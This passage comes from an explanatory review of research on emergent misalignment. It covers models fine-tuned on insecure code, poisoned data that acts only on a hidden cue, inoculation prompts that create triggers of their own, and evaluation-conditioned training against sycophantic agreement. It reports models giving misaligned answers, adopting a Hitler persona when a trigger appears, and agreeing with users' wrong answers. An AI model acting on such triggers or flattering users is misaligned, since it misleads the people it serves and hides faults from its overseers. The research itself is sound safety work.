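| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chats | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 helpful chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

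The questions, such as one asking how to make money quickly, had nothing to do with programming. In another experiment, the training recipes contained poison only when they included fish, and the model later gave misaligned answers to some questions about the sea but not to the ordinary versions of those questions.

The toy calculation with g and s gives one explanation. If training includes ordinary chats in which harmful output must score zero, then 3g must be zero, and the only solution is g = 0 and s = 10, the narrow one that was too far away before. A question laid out like a coding task might then activate s at half strength and score 5, even though ordinary chats score 0.

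On this explanation, the chats distinguish good behaviour from the broad rule, but not from a rule that allows harm only near code. The view based on objective and data is useful here because it shows that this conditional rule fits all the training. Which cue the model uses depends on what it treats as similar to its training, and the reward doesn't determine that.

Models trained on insecure code and then on helpful chats misbehaved much less than models trained on a mixture of the two. Some misbehaviour remained, much as some maze agents kept their early preferences through a second stage of training. The difference between the two procedures is hard to attribute to order alone, because they also used different amounts of each kind of data.

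Inoculation can create triggers of its own. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, even "You are a direct, honest assistant" could bring out misaligned answers. The honesty prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. They also inoculated models against adopting Hitler's identity with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a prompt, but nearly always did with that prompt. Some also did when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

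Training a model on its own answers reduced misalignment in some cases. GPT-4.1 was inoculated while it learned to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the original prompt, it later gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had trained on its own false answers, and about 22% of the time if the answers came from another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved, but Qwen3-32B did not. In reinforcement learning, a model also learns from its own output, so the triggers may be weaker there.

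Most of these tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or open-weight models, so they don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would behave. The results already matter to developers, because MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation prompts in Anthropic's production training. A low rate on ordinary questions would not be enough to show that the prompts had worked.

### Describing the evaluator

Inoculation separates a known fault from the rest of the training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to make the intended reading simple even when the feedback contains faults throughout. They label each training prompt with a description of the evaluator, including the evaluator's biases. When they use the finished model, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training.

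Their argument starts from simplicity bias. A pretrained model may learn the intended rule despite an evaluator's scattered mistakes, but a systematic mistake, such as rewarding agreement with the user, is simple enough for it to learn too. If a label describes the evaluator, "satisfy the evaluator described here" becomes another simple rule, and one that explains the mistakes. Their method encourages the model to simulate the evaluator, which is usually the failure that designers fear, and then changes the evaluator.

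In the first experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles labeled by their slant, progressive or conservative. They then asked the model for articles under a new label, "UNBIASED". An AI judge rated the model as even-handed on 64.8% of paired questions, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with randomly shuffled labels.

The original model scored 82.0% before any of this training. Evaluation-conditioned training undid part of the damage from the slanted articles but did not make the model more even-handed than it was originally. The trained model did refuse fewer requests than the original. The new label also lies between slants the model saw in training, so this experiment doesn't test whether the method can reach a standard outside the range of its training labels.

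The second experiment comes closer to that test. Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user had added two single-digit numbers correctly. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s was a "suggestibility" between 0.5 and 1.5. The model saw a label giving the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, lower than any value in training.

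Without the label, the reward favoured neither honesty nor agreement. The average value of s was 1, so a model that always agreed with mistaken users earned as much on average as an honest one. The original model agreed almost every time, and training hardly changed that.

| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
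| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The rates of false agreement appear to be shares of all questions, since the two figures for the original model add up to 100%. Users were wrong about half the time, so a rate of 47.4% means the model accepted nearly every wrong answer.

Correct labels gave the mistakes a simple explanation, and they also let the model identify the examples where honesty earned more than agreement. Honesty earned more whenever s was below 1, so about half of the training examples rewarded it directly. Going from those labels to 0% is a smaller step than going from an evaluator who always rewards flattery to one who never does.

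The averages also combine two different outcomes. Harris and colleagues trained nine models with correct labels, changing only the random seed. Six learned to follow the label, while three stayed close to their initial flattery. Brown and Young's single runs could not have shown this split. Chance differences in training led to different policies, which favours the view that the course of training determines which policy a model adopts. However, the other three models might still have learned to follow the label with longer training.

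Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might not respond as intended to a label describing an ideal evaluator. During training, each label helps the model predict how a real process will score its answer, but no ideal evaluator has ever scored the model. The model might then behave as it would for the most similar real evaluator, which makes mistakes. They still expect the label to have some influence. However, their experiments used only short answers and simple labels, and they have not yet compared the method with inoculation.
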